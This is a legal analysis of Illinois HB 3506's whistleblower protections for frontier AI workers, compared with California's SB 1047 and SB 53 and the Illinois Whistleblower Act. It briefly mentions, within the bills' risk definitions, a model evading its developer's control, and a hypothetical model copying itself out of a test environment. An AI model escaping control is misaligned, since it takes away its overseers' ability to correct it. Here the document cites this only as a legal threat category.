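# Whistleblower protections for frontier AI employees in Illinois HB 3506 (2025)

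## The law before the bill: California's SB 1047 and the Illinois Whistleblower Act

Illinois House Bill 3506, the Artificial Intelligence Safety and Security Protocol Act, would have protected workers at the largest AI developers who reported risks of mass death or of damage above a billion dollars. Representative Daniel Didech filed it in February 2025. It passed one House committee, stalled in April and never reached a floor vote.

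SB 1047, a California bill on advanced AI, would have given AI workers whistleblower protections, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024. Illinois already had its Whistleblower Act, which covered workers in every industry. Legislators had broadened the Act from January 1, 2025, five weeks before Didech filed HB 3506.

### Dangers that break no law

A whistleblower law stops an employer from punishing a worker who reports wrongdoing, which usually means a breach of some other law. Section 1102.5 of the California Labor Code, as published in Justia's *2024 California Code* (2024), protects an employee who takes information to a government agency, a superior or a colleague with authority to investigate, provided the employee has "reasonable cause to believe" that it reveals a breach of a statute or regulation. It also bars company policies that prevent such reports. Subsection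 (h), as published in FindLaw's *California Code, Labor Code*, bars an employer from punishing an employee because a relative blew the whistle. The section does not protect an employee who reports something dangerous but lawful.

That gap is wide for AI. If a developer trains a model that could help someone design a pathogen, then skips its own planned safety tests before release, it may have violated only company policy. An expert group that Newsom convened after the veto wrote in June 2025 that conduct clearly posing a risk "may not violate any existing laws". Supporters of *SB 53* (2025), California's next AI bill, quoted the passage to the legislature, and it appears in the Assembly's analysis of the bill.

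*Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, an analysis by the legal research group LawAI, identifies another gap in section 1102.5, which covers employees but not contractors. AI companies often use contractors for safety evaluation and for red-teaming, which means trying to make a model misbehave to find its weaknesses. The section therefore doesn't protect some of the people best placed to notice a danger.

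### OpenAI's exit agreements

Contracts can silence people whom the law would otherwise protect. In May 2024, Kelsey Piper of Vox described the papers that OpenAI had been giving to departing staff. The agreement barred them for life from criticizing the company or even admitting that the agreement existed, according to Pixel Envy's *OpenAI Documents Reveal Punitive Tactics Toward Former Employees*. Many staff held vested equity, a stake in the company that they had already earned, and risked losing it if they spoke out.

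Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, replied that the company had never taken back anyone's vested equity. He said the provision should never have been in the documents and that he had not known about it. Within days, Vox obtained exit documents that Altman and other senior executives had signed, according to Gizmodo's *How OpenAI Used Equity to Silence Dissent*. OpenAI then wrote to former employees on May 23 that it would not cancel vested equity. It dropped the language from its exit papers and released former staff from their promise not to criticize it, except where that promise was mutual, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024).

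In July 2024 news broke of a whistleblower complaint to the Securities and Exchange Commission, the federal markets regulator. The complaint alleged that OpenAI had made staff waive their federal rights to whistleblower compensation, according to Reuters' *OpenAI whistleblowers ask SEC to investigate alleged restrictive non-disclosure agreements* (2024). Senator Chuck Grassley then asked Altman whether the restrictive terms were gone and how many employees had sought the company's permission to give information to federal authorities (Grassley, 2024). In April 2025 twelve former OpenAI employees filed a brief in Elon Musk's lawsuit against the company. One of them, Todor Markov, who had moved to the rival developer Anthropic, declared that Altman had lied to employees about how much he knew of the company's practices (Fortune, 2025). Altman's public account contradicts Markov's accusation.

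More recently, OpenAI fired three safety researchers for allegedly sharing confidential information with an outside AI safety organization, Nolan (2026) reported in *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions*. OpenAI says they broke its rules on sensitive information. The researchers call that a pretext and say the company punished them for being outspoken or for working with outsiders, according to NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026). Charlie Bullock, a lawyer at LawAI whom Nolan quotes, said California law protects disclosures to the government or inside the company, but he knew of no law that protects disclosures to private groups. He thought this limit was probably right. SB 1047 and the Illinois Act have the same limit, so neither would protect a worker who took a warning to a nonprofit or a newspaper.

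### SB 1047's whistleblower clause

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) would have put safety duties on developers of "covered models", meaning models that took more than 10^26 computing operations and cost more than $100 million to train, along with some costly modified versions. Developers would have had to write and follow a safety protocol, keep the ability to shut a model down, and hire an outside auditor each year from 2026. Section 22607 was the whistleblower clause.

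SB 1047 would have protected reports on two subjects. The first was a breach of the bill's own safety duties, which section 1102.5 would have covered anyway once those duties became law. The second, which was new, was an unreasonable risk that an AI model would cause "critical harm" or contribute materially to it, "even if the employer is not out of compliance with any law". The model did not have to be a covered one, so staff at a large developer could have reported risks from a smaller model that the rest of the bill did not regulate.

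Either way, the employee needed reasonable cause to believe the information showed such a breach or risk, and had to report it to the state Attorney General or the Labor Commissioner. The bill would have barred the developer from retaliating or from preventing the report, including through employment terms such as gag clauses or attempts to enforce them. The National Law Review judged this a notable step toward the demands of a June 2024 open letter, in which OpenAI employees asked AI companies not to punish people who take concerns outside the company when internal processes fail. The employees also wanted freedom to warn the public, so the bill met their demands only in part.

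"Critical harm" set a high bar. The definition had four heads:

- mass casualties from the creation or use of a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- mass casualties, or at least $500 million in damage, from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure;
- harm on that same scale from a model that acts with limited human oversight and does something that would be a serious crime if a person did it;
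- other grave harms to public safety of comparable severity.

The bill did not specify how many casualties counted as "mass casualties". It excluded harm from information that an ordinary person could reasonably find elsewhere, so a worker worried about a model's answers on toxins, for example, would have needed some idea of what was already public.

SB 1047 defined the "employees" who could report broadly, including corporate officers as well as contractors, subcontractors and unpaid advisors whose work involved assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical harm. A freelance red-teamer would have qualified, as would an academic who advised a safety team without pay.

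The bill would also have required developers to run an internal channel for anonymous reports, open to their contractors' staff. Workers would have needed only a good faith belief that the developer had broken the law, made misleading statements about its safety protocol or failed to tell employees about known risks. The developer would have had to update the person who reported at least monthly, show the report at least quarterly to officers and directors it did not implicate, and keep the records for seven years. One weakness was that the ban on retaliation named only disclosures to the two state offices. A worker identified as the source of an internal report would have had to rely mostly on section 1102.5, which covers only reports about violations of law.

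SB 1047's fine for retaliation was far smaller than its maximum fine for violations that caused or threatened harm. For retaliation, the bill used the existing fine in section 1102.5, which LawAI puts at $10,000 per violation. A first violation that led to death, injury or property damage, or that posed an imminent threat to public safety, could bring a fine of up to 10 percent of the cost of the computing power used in training, or $10 million for a model at the $100 million threshold. The Attorney General could sue for damages and court orders as well as fines, and an employee could ask a court for a temporary or preliminary injunction.

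Newsom vetoed the bill on September 29, 2024. In *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) objected that the bill regulated models by their size and cost and ignored whether they were used in high-risk settings. He argued that smaller, specialized models might prove just as dangerous. This objection applies poorly to section 22607, which would have protected reports of critical harm involving models of any size, though only at companies that had also built a covered model. The message does not mention whistleblowers. That omission does not imply that Newsom approved of the clause, but nothing in the veto prevented another legislature from borrowing it.

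### The Illinois Whistleblower Act from 2025

Illinois had meanwhile rewritten its general whistleblower law. Until the end of 2024, the state's Whistleblower Act protected only reports of lawbreaking made to public authorities. Walters, in *Amended Illinois Whistleblower Act Increases Protections for Internal Reports*, cites a Granite City police dispatcher whose case failed in 2020 because she had reported her captain's retaliation to her supervising lieutenant rather than an outside body. The Illinois General Assembly's *Public Act 103-0867*, which Governor JB Pritzker approved in August 2024, changed both requirements for claims arising or complaints filed on or after January 1, 2025.

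Section 15 of the Illinois *Whistleblower Act* now protects disclosures to a government or law enforcement agency, in court or in a public body's proceedings, and to a supervisor, principal officer or board member. The employee must believe in good faith that the employer's activity, policy or practice either violates a law or "poses a substantial and specific danger to employees, public health, or safety". An engineer who thinks her company's model could guide a novice through making a nerve agent therefore does not have to identify a law the company has broken. She also does not have to estimate a death toll, because the Act sets no threshold. An employer would probably answer that a prediction about what strangers might do with a model is not a "specific" danger, and no definition in the Act resolves the question.

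Illinois replaced its "reasonable cause to believe" standard, which California still uses, with "good faith belief". The old standard requires that the worker sincerely believed the report and that the facts gave reasonable grounds for it. The new one appears to require only sincerity. If a researcher reads an ambiguous test result as a sign of danger and more senior colleagues read it as noise, a court applying the stricter standard could agree with the colleagues and dismiss the claim. Under the looser standard, the researcher's honesty should be enough, though Illinois courts had not yet defined "good faith belief" when Walters wrote in early 2025. LawAI describes even the stricter standard as generally friendly to whistleblowers.

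The Act is less generous about who counts as an employee, though it does not simply leave contractors out. It covers any individual whom an employer permits to work, unless three things are all true:

1. the person is free from the employer's control, both under the contract and in practice;
2. the work falls outside the employer's usual business, or happens away from all its places of business (with an exception for staffing agencies);
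3. the person has an independently established trade or business.

A worker who is called a contractor but sits in the developer's office and takes daily instructions would fail the first condition, and so would be protected. A consultant who tests models for several companies, from her own premises and by her own methods, would meet all three conditions and so would not be protected, though SB 1047 would have covered both workers.

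The Act is also weak on gag clauses. Section 10 forbids an employer from making, adopting or enforcing any "rule, regulation, or policy" that prevents an employee from giving information to a government or law enforcement agency. The 2024 amendment did not change this section, which dates from 2004, so it still covers only reports of lawbreaking and still uses the older test of reasonable cause. As a result, an Illinois company may not fire a worker for telling the Attorney General about a lawful danger, but section 10 does not stop it from having a policy against telling. Section 10 also does not mention contracts, and OpenAI's terms were in a contract. A worker might get around this through the definition of retaliatory action, which includes any "non-employment action" that would dissuade a reasonable worker from disclosing. A threat to cancel a worker's equity could plausibly qualify,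 though the Act does not mention equity.

A worker who suffers retaliation for making a report, or for refusing to take part in something unlawful, can sue under section 30. The court may order reinstatement with the same seniority, back pay with interest at 9 percent a year, front pay, up to $10,000 in liquidated damages (a sum that needs no proof of exact loss), and litigation costs including attorney's fees. It must also award the worker a civil penalty of $10,000. The right to sue does not extend to section 10, so a worker who is under an unlawful gag policy but has not been punished must rely on the Attorney General to act.

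Section 31 gives the Attorney General a new power to investigate, issue subpoenas and sue over any practice the Act prohibits. The Attorney General can seek the worker's remedies on the worker's behalf, plus up to $10,000 for each repeat violation within five years. A violation is also a Class A misdemeanor, as it has been since 2004. Walters lists the offense among the additions, but Public Act 103-0867 changed only the heading of the section that contains it, from "Civil penalty" to "Criminal penalty".

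These sums are small for a frontier developer. LawAI argues that California's $10,000 fine cannot deter a company with revenue above $500 million, and the same argument applies to the fixed amounts in Illinois. Reinstatement and back pay probably matter more. But the employer has a complete defense if it acted "solely" on other grounds, so a case like the OpenAI firings, where the company cites a breach of information policy, would depend on whether that breach was the only reason.

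Illinois nonetheless started from broader general protection than California. Its Act covered dangers that broke no law, required a weaker showing of belief, and at least included contractors who work under the company's control in its definition of an employee. California was ahead on one point, since its ban on gag policies extends to reports made inside the company. The practical difficulty for Illinois was that its Act binds only employers with at least one employee in the state, while Newsom counted 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies in California.

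## What HB 3506 would have protected, and how it stalled

HB 3506 went through three versions in two months. Didech filed the first, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety and Security Protocol Act*, on February 7, 2025. On March 20 a House committee replaced the entire text with the first *Amendment to House Bill 3506* (2025). On April 8 Didech filed a second *Amendment to House Bill 3506* (2025), which would have replaced the entire text again, but the House never adopted it.

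Most of the bill concerned the companies' own safety work. A developer would have had to publish and follow a safety and security protocol covering how it tests for severe risks, what level of risk it considers intolerable and what it does when a model passes that level. It would also have had to publish regular reports on its risk assessments and hire an outside auditor every year to check that it had followed the protocol. The Attorney General could have sought a penalty of up to $1 million for a breach of these duties. In all three versions, this penalty, the largest in the bill, did not apply to retaliation under section 30, the whistleblower section.

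| | Introduced text (February 7) | Committee text (March 20) | Floor text (April 8, never adopted) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protected reports outside the company | To the Attorney General | To any government or law enforcement agency | As in the committee text |
| Test for those reports | Reasonable cause to believe | Good faith belief | Good faith belief |
| Reports to superiors | Only under the existing Whistleblower Act | Protected | Protected |
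| Contractors and unpaid advisors | Employees, if they work on "critical harm" | Employees, if they work on critical risk | Ban on gag clauses only |
| Published risk reports | Every 90 days | Every 90 days | Every 180 days |
| Auditor's report | Public | Public | Open to the Attorney General only |

### What counted as a critical risk

A protected report had to concern a "critical risk". In the introduced text this meant a foreseeable and non-trivial risk that a developer's work on a foundation model (a general-purpose model trained on broad data) would kill or seriously injure more than 100 people, or do more than $1 billion in damage. The harm had to come about in one of four ways:

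- the creation and release of a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- a cyberattack;
- conduct with limited human intervention that would be a crime if a person did it, provided the crime requires intent, recklessness or gross negligence;
- a model's evasion of control by its developer or user.

If a person inflicted the harm, it counted only where the developer's activities had made it substantially easier or more likely.

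The committee changed "non-trivial" to "material" and moved the fourth item, loss of control, into the safety protocol, where a company's tests would have had to allow for the possibility that a model could evade control. The loss for whistleblowers was probably small, because a model that escaped and then killed a hundred people would usually have carried out a cyberattack or done something that would be a crime if a human did it. But an engineer who saw a model copy itself out of a test environment would also have had to explain which weapon, attack or crime might follow.

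### The introduced text

As introduced, section 30 of the bill applied the existing Whistleblower Act, without its criminal penalties, to an employee who gave information to the Attorney General with reasonable cause to believe that the developer's activities posed "unreasonable or substantial critical risk". The bill did not define "unreasonable" or "substantial".

Section 30 would have added little for ordinary employees. Since January, the Act had protected employees who reported danger in good faith to any government agency or to their own superiors, while section 30 covered reports to fewer recipients and set a stricter test of belief. Employees would have kept the Act's broader protections because section 40 of the introduced text preserved existing remedies.

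Contractors had more to gain from the bill, but its drafting made their protection uncertain. It defined "employee" to include contractors, subcontractors and unpaid advisors who dealt with "the risk of critical harm from covered models and covered model derivatives". HB 3506 does not define critical harm, covered models or covered model derivatives. California's SB 1047 defined all three, so the drafter evidently copied its wording without adapting it. A court might have read "critical harm" as "critical risk", but a company fighting a contractor's lawsuit could have argued that the phrase imported California's thresholds or that it covered nobody. The committee text fixed the mistake by substituting "critical risk".

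### The committee text

The committee version set out its own rules:

- Subsection (c) barred any "rule, regulation, or policy" that prevented an employee from reporting a critical risk to a government or law enforcement agency.
- Subsection (d) barred retaliation for making such a report, or for threatening to make one.
- Subsection (e) gave the same protection to reports to a supervisor, principal officer or board member.
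- Subsection (f) barred threats of retaliation.

Subsections (c) and (d) used different tests of belief. The ban on gag policies applied only where the employee had reasonable cause to believe the information showed a critical risk, while the ban on retaliation required only a good faith belief. HB 3506 copied both provisions, including the mismatch, from the Whistleblower Act as the Illinois General Assembly had amended it in 2024.

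A researcher might sincerely read a noisy test result as proof that a model could help someone build a pathogen, even though no reasonable colleague would agree. Under HB 3506, her employer could have kept a policy that forbade her to tell the Attorney General, but could not have fired her for breaking it. Under subsection (f), a policy that threatened dismissal for such a report would arguably have been an unlawful threat. If so, employers could only have kept policies that forbade the report without threatening a penalty, which would mostly have deterred employees who did not know their rights.

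The official summary of the amendment, in the Illinois General Assembly's *HB3506* (2025), describes a ban on gag policies that uses a good faith belief standard and covers reports to superiors. The amendment contains no such ban. The summary appears to have merged subsections (c), (d) and (e).

A worker who suffered retaliation could have sued under section 45, and the Attorney General could have investigated and sued under section 40. Both sections copy the Whistleblower Act almost word for word, down to the $10,000 sums. What the committee text added was broader coverage:

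- Unlike the Act, HB 3506 did not require the danger to be "specific".
- Critical risk included a billion dollars of purely financial damage. A cyberattack that emptied bank accounts and injured nobody might not count as a danger to health or safety under the Act.
- Contractors and unpaid advisors who worked on critical risk counted as employees even if they were truly independent.
- The ban on gag policies, unlike the Act's, covered dangers that break no law.

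In other respects the bill was narrower than the Act. Section 20 of the Act protects employees who refuse to take part in unlawful work, but the bill did not, and a danger that threatened twenty people fell below its threshold. Subsection (i) kept the Act in force alongside the bill, so a worker could have relied on whichever was stronger. The bill also copied the Act's defense for employers that acted "solely" on other grounds, but those grounds could not include the employee's exercise of rights under either law. An employer therefore could not have escaped section 30 by showing that it had punished the worker for a report that only the Act protected.

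The committee also changed which companies the bill covered. The introduced text applied to anyone who had ever trained a single foundation model with at least $100 million of computing power. The committee text applied to a "large developer", defined as one that had spent $100 million on computing for foundation models within the previous 12 months, and had developed at least one model whose computing cost $5 million or more. The new definition would have added a company that spread its spending over several mid-sized models, and dropped one whose only very large model was more than a year old. Staff at the second company would have lost the bill's protection even if the model were still in public use.

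### The internal channel

All three versions required an internal reporting channel much like SB 1047's, with anonymous reporting, monthly updates, records kept for seven years, and quarterly reports to officers and directors who had no conflict of interest. In the committee and floor texts, employees could use the channel if they believed in good faith that information showed a critical risk.

Monthly updates to an anonymous person would have required a two-way messaging system that concealed the person's identity. The quarterly rule matters more because it would have prevented a middle manager from keeping an unwelcome warning from the board for long. If the harm later occurred, the records would have shown which directors had known about the warning and when.

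The channel's weakness was enforcement. Section 45 would have let employees sue only over retaliation, so a worker whose company had no channel, or ignored what came through it, would have depended on the Attorney General to seek a court order. A worker whose identity leaked might also have had trouble showing that subsection (e) applied, because it protected reports to a "supervisor, principal officer, or board member", and an anonymous hotline is none of these. The bill's definition of supervisor, though, included anyone with managerial authority to take corrective action on critical risk, which would probably have covered a safety executive who ran the channel but perhaps not an outside firm that ran it for the company.

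### The floor text and contractors

Didech's floor amendment removed contractors, subcontractors and unpaid advisors from the definition of employee. It instead added subsection (i), which would have barred a large developer from entering into a contract that prevented these people from reporting information to a government or law enforcement agency if they had reasonable cause to believe it showed a critical risk.

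A freelance red-teamer who went to the Attorney General and then lost her next contract could have sued under the committee text. The floor text would have removed both that claim and her access to the internal channel. She might have argued that she was still an "individual permitted to work by a large developer", since the floor text did not copy the Whistleblower Act's exclusion of independent contractors. But the amendment had deleted contractors from the definition and put them in a separate subsection, and a court would probably have read that as excluding them.

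The new subsection dealt with contracts, while the ban that protected employees still mentioned only rules, regulations and policies. As a result, the floor text would have expressly barred a consultant's agreement from prohibiting reports of critical risks, but a company could have argued that the same prohibition in an employee's severance agreement was not a "policy".

The other changes in the floor text also favored companies. Risk reports became half as frequent. Companies no longer had to publish the auditor's report, but they had to keep it for five years and show it to the Attorney General on request. They could also redact published documents to protect the privacy of customers or employees.

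### Whether the bill would have reached California

In the committee and floor texts, the main duties in section 30 applied to a large developer "that has one or more employees in this State". Read literally, this phrase does not require the protected employee to work in Illinois. If a large developer had one salesperson in Chicago, the section could also bar it from punishing a researcher in San Francisco.

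Illinois courts would probably have rejected that reading. The phrase comes from the Whistleblower Act, which courts have already read as limited to Illinois. In *James Perez v. Staples Contract & Commercial*, which Judge Brennan (2022) wrote for the federal appeals court that covers Illinois, a sales representative had refused to help sell a detergent that was illegal in New York but lawful in Illinois. According to the law firm Sandberg Phoenix, the trial and appeals courts both held that "a State" law in the Act means an Illinois law, and both cited a presumption that the Act has no effect outside the state. Jackson Lewis' *Seventh Circuit Affirms Summary Judgment Ruling Against Illinois Employee* describes Perez as an Illinois employee, so the courts did not have to decide where a worker must be for the Act to apply.

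Under the reasoning in *Perez*, even an engineer in Chicago who reported a breach of a California AI safety law could not rely on the part of the Act that protects reports of lawbreaking. She would have to show a danger instead, and HB 3506 would have strengthened the protection for reports of danger.

The nearest test for a worker's location comes from consumer law. In *Avery v. State Farm* (2005), the Illinois Supreme Court held that the state's Consumer Fraud Act applies only if the events in dispute happened "primarily and substantially in Illinois". The Illinois Appellate Court applied this test in *Landau v. CNA Financial Corporation*, where a Pennsylvania resident sued under the same statute. Illinois courts have also dismissed claims over contracts made and performed in Florida, although one side pointed to clauses choosing Illinois law.

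If courts had applied the same test to HB 3506, the bill would almost certainly not have covered a researcher who worked in San Francisco, reported to a manager there and lost her job there. Sending her report to the Illinois Attorney General would have added only one event in Illinois, which would probably not have been enough. Someone who worked from home in Chicago for a Californian developer would have had a good claim. The test depends on where the dispute took place, and a retaliation dispute is about the firing, so it would probably not have helped the San Francisco researcher to argue that a critical risk threatens people in Illinois wherever a company trains its models.

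Justice Freeman also raised a constitutional concern in a separate opinion in the Illinois Supreme Court's *Avery* decision. Writing about contract claims, he thought that even State Farm's being based in Illinois did not give the state enough interest to apply its law to policyholders elsewhere, partly because nothing suggested that their own states would fail to protect them. A developer based in California lacks even that link to Illinois.

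A company that had to build an internal reporting channel for its Illinois staff could easily have opened it to all employees, though its California staff would have had no right under Illinois law to demand access.

### From committee to the Rules Committee

The bill went to the House Cybersecurity, Data Analytics, & IT Committee, where Didech was vice-chair, on March 11. The committee adopted his amendment by voice vote on March 20 and then passed the amended bill 7 to 4, according to the Illinois General Assembly's *House Cybersecurity, Data Analytics, & IT Committee Hearing Details* (2025). The Illinois General Assembly's *House Committee Roll Call* (2025) lists David Friess, Norine Hammond, Paul Jacobs and Jeff Keicher as voting against it and Jaime Andrade as not voting. All four who voted against it were Republicans, according to Open States' *Vote on HB 3646* (2025). The same four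 supported another AI bill that day, HB 3646, which extended a state task force on AI and passed the committee 12 to 0.

Miller (2025), in *AI safety bill advances to Illinois House floor*, reported that the tech industry and other business groups also opposed the bill, and that the committee voted after Didech had agreed to keep working on amendments. The seven yes votes came from Didech, Anthony DeLuca, Kimberly Du Buclet, Jennifer Gong-Gershowitz, Edgar González Jr., Rita Mayfield and Abdelnasser Rashid. In its *End of Session Report* (2025), the Illinois Chamber of Commerce called the bill "inherently problematic from a compliance perspective" and warned that it would raise many concerns about trade secrets. The Chamber's entry on the bill discusses risk assessments and audits but does not mention whistleblowers.

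The bill reached second reading, the stage at which the House can amend a bill on the floor, on March 26 and advanced no further. Didech filed the floor amendment on April 8. Its less frequent reports and private audit would have answered some of the Chamber's complaints, but nothing on record shows who asked for the changes or why the amendment dropped protection for contractors. The committee met on the morning of April 8 and unanimously recommended a floor amendment to another bill. The Illinois General Assembly's *Bill Status for HB 3506* (2025) shows no vote on Didech's amendment.

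On April 11 the bill went back to the Rules Committee under Rule 19(a), which automatically returns bills that miss a House deadline. Another AI bill, the Illinois General Assembly's *HB3529* (2025), had gone back under the same rule on March 21, the day after a committee hearing that ended without a vote on it. A bill in the Rules Committee is dormant, but the committee can send it forward again until the legislature's term ends.

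Neither the official record nor the Chamber's report explains why HB 3506 missed its deadline. Time was short, since the amendment needed a committee recommendation and adoption by the House, and the bill then needed a final vote, all within three days. Business opposition may also have mattered, but the bill had already passed committee despite it.

The last action listed on FastDemocracy's bill-tracking page, *HB 3506* (2025), is Representative Matt Hanson signing on as a co-sponsor on January 21, 2026. The bill will lapse when the 104th General Assembly ends in January 2027. Eight days after Hanson signed on, Didech turned to a new bill, filing the Illinois General Assembly's *HB4705* (2026), which covers large AI developers and chatbot providers and has its own whistleblower protections. Illinois enacted a different bill, SB 315, later that year, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois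 Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026).

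## California's SB 53 compared with HB 3506

While HB 3506 stalled in Illinois, the California legislature was considering very similar whistleblower protections. They became part of SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which Governor Newsom signed in September 2025 and which took effect on January 1, 2026.

### Shared wording in early 2025

Senator Scott Wiener, who also authored SB 1047, introduced SB 53 on January 7, 2025 as a bare statement of intent. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) first included a whistleblower chapter in its amended draft of February 27, twenty days after Didech filed HB 3506.

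The two texts matched closely. Both defined "critical risk" with the same thresholds of 100 people or $1 billion and the same four routes to harm, but the risk had to be "non-trivial" in Illinois and "material" in California. Both covered any developer that had trained one model with $100 million of computing power. Both also contained the same stray reference to "critical harm from covered models", which neither defined. Wiener's next amendment to the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), on March 27, left the whistleblower chapter unchanged.

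This much overlap is probably not a coincidence. SB 1047 explains the stray phrase but not the thresholds, since it used "mass casualties" and $500 million. HB 3506 came first, so its drafter cannot have copied the published text of SB 53. Neither bill names a source. SB 53's drafter may have copied HB 3506, or an outside group may have given both legislators the same draft.

California's draft was already stronger than HB 3506 in some ways. It protected reports of false statements about risk, required notices to staff and made retaliation easier to prove. It also met less resistance. The Senate Judiciary Committee's analysis for its April 8 hearing, *SB 53*, lists no opponents, and the full Senate passed the bill 37 to 0 in May. At that stage the bill contained only the whistleblower chapter and a plan for a public computing cluster. HB 3506 combined similar protections with audits and published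 risk reports, and Illinois business groups probably objected most to these additions.

### How the coverage narrowed

Over the summer, Wiener added safety duties for developers. According to an Assembly committee's analysis of *SB 53*, the July version renamed the danger "catastrophic risk" and kept the threshold at 100 people. It still protected contractors, and it extended the ban on gag policies to contracts. It would also have barred developers from silencing outside firms that helped them assess catastrophic risk, or those firms' employees.

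Amendments on September 5 removed contractors from the new protection and limited it to "covered employees", defined in the law as those "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". The death threshold had already fallen to 50, one of the few changes that helped whistleblowers. The Assembly committee heard the bill again on September 11 because the changes were substantial, according to a transcript in CalMatters' *Assembly Standing Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection* (2025). The Assembly passed the bill the next day. The Senate agreed to the changes 29 to 8 on September 13, according to LegiScan's *CA SB53* (2025).

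The committee's September analysis, *SB 53*, lists the removal of contractors among changes made "to address opposition concerns" and notes that the removal left red-teamers and auditors unprotected. *California's New AI Safety Law Created the Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, published by the San Francisco Public Press, gives the fullest account of the reasons. Sunny Gandhi of Encode, an advocacy group that co-sponsored the bill, told the Public Press that AI companies had pressed Wiener's team about trade secrets and bad publicity. Wiener said he could not recall the details. His staff acknowledged talks with TechNet, a trade group, and "technical assistance" from Anthropic, but the Public Press found no record of who had asked for which change.

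Didech's floor amendment had similarly narrowed HB 3506 in April by removing contractors from its definition of employee. Unlike SB 53, the amended bill still covered every ordinary employee.

### What the law protects

SB 53's whistleblower chapter runs from section 1107 to section 1107.2 of the Labor Code. Section 1107, as published in Counsel Stack's *California § 1107* (2025), defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's work on a foundation model will "materially contribute" to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The harm must come from a single incident in which the model does one of the following:

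- gives expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carries out a cyberattack, or does what would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, with no meaningful human oversight;
- evades the control of its developer or user.

The definition excludes risks from information that is publicly available in similar form and from lawful federal government activity. A fall in share value does not count as property damage.

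The table compares the enacted law with HB 3506's committee text, the last version that a committee approved.

| | SB 53 as enacted | HB 3506 committee text | Broader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who may report a danger that breaks no law | Covered employees | All employees, plus contractors and unpaid advisors who work on critical risk | HB 3506 |
| People killed or seriously injured | More than 50 | More than 100 | SB 53 |
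| Model evades control | Counts | Counts only if it leads to a listed weapon, cyberattack or crime | SB 53 |
| Cyberattacks | Only without meaningful human oversight | Any that a model conducts or assists | HB 3506 |
| Belief needed for protection from retaliation | Reasonable cause | Good faith | HB 3506 |
| Reports outside the company | Attorney General or a federal authority | Any government or law enforcement agency | HB 3506 |
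| Gag clauses | Rules, policies and contracts | Rules and policies | SB 53 |
| Notices to staff | Required | Not required | SB 53 |
| Who may use the internal channel | Covered employees | All employees, and the same contractors and advisors | HB 3506 |
| Stated remedies | Injunctions and attorney's fees | Also reinstatement, back pay and fixed sums | HB 3506 |

California protects an employee who reports a catastrophic risk only if the employee has reasonable cause to believe that the risk makes the developer's work a "specific and substantial danger to the public health or safety" (section 1107.1, in the text published by FindLaw). HB 3506 had no such test. A model that could steal a billion dollars from bank accounts without human direction would pose a catastrophic risk, but the company could argue that the theft endangers nobody's health or safety. If courts agreed, the billion-dollar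 threshold would do very little to protect whistleblowers.

A covered employee may also report a breach of SB 53's safety duties. Both kinds of report may go to the outside authorities, to a person with authority over the employee, or to another covered employee who can investigate or correct the problem. An employee may use the Attorney General's existing whistleblower hotline. HB 3506's list of internal recipients (supervisors, principal officers and board members) was about as broad, though it might not have included a colleague who investigates complaints but manages nobody.

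SB 53's ban on gag clauses is stronger than HB 3506's because it covers contracts. A developer may not make a covered employee sign an exit agreement that forbids a protected report to the Attorney General, though it may still ask the employee not to talk to the press. A second provision bars contracts that stop covered employees from reporting ordinary lawbreaking under section 1102.5. Other employees lack this protection because section 1102.5's own ban mentions only rules, regulations and policies.

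SB 53 requires developers to tell covered employees about these rights, either by posting a notice at work and giving equivalent notice to new and remote staff, or by sending a written notice each year that every covered employee acknowledges. Such a rule would have mattered more in HB 3506, because the bill's mismatched tests of belief would have let companies keep some gag policies even though they could not punish employees for breaking them.

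The two texts are most alike on the internal channel. Both require monthly updates and quarterly reports, but only HB 3506 requires companies to keep the records for seven years. In California, only "large frontier developers" must run a channel, meaning companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue that have trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10^26 computing operations. In January 2026, LawAI knew of only one such company, OpenAI, though others have probably qualified since then with newer models.

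### Two tiers of employees

Section 1102.5 still protects employees who are not "covered" when they report lawbreaking, and SB 53 greatly expanded what counts as lawbreaking. A large frontier developer must now publish a safety framework and comply with it. If the framework promises a certain test before release and the company skips it, section 1102.5 protects any employee who has reasonable cause to believe this happened and reports it to a government agency. Before 2026, skipping the test might only have violated the company's own policy.

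LawAI lists other breaches that any employee can report, including materially false statements about catastrophic risk and failure to report a critical safety incident to the state. Developers have 15 days to report an incident, or 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

The second tier does not protect warnings about dangers that break no law. For example, an engineer on a product team might find that a model gives dangerously good advice on making a nerve agent. If her company has followed its framework and made no false statements, she has no clear protection under either section, though a colleague on the safety team who reported the same finding could be protected. HB 3506 would have protected both of them, and the Illinois Whistleblower Act already does if the danger is "substantial and specific". In California, the engineer's best option may be the common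 law, which lets employees sue over firings that violate public policy.

Under SB 53, Section 1107.1 protects covered employees who report danger from a foreseeable risk, even if no harm has occurred yet. The San Francisco Public Press describes the law as narrower than it is, reporting that three of the four reportable problems require someone to have been injured or killed already. Those four are the "critical safety incidents", which determine who counts as a covered employee and what companies must report to the state. They do not limit what a covered employee may report.

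### Suing over retaliation

SB 53 makes retaliation easier to prove. The employee must first show, on the balance of probabilities, that protected activity was a "contributing factor" in the punishment. The developer must then prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have taken the same action anyway for legitimate, independent reasons.

HB 3506 gave employers a defense if they had acted "solely" on other grounds. Suppose a company fires a researcher partly because she reported a critical risk and partly because she copied confidential files. Under HB 3506 the defense would fail, since the report was one of the reasons. In California the company could still win by showing clearly that it would have fired her over the files alone. HB 3506 was therefore tougher on employers with mixed motives. But California sets a higher standard of proof, so a company that denied any link to the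 report would have found its defense easier to establish under HB 3506.

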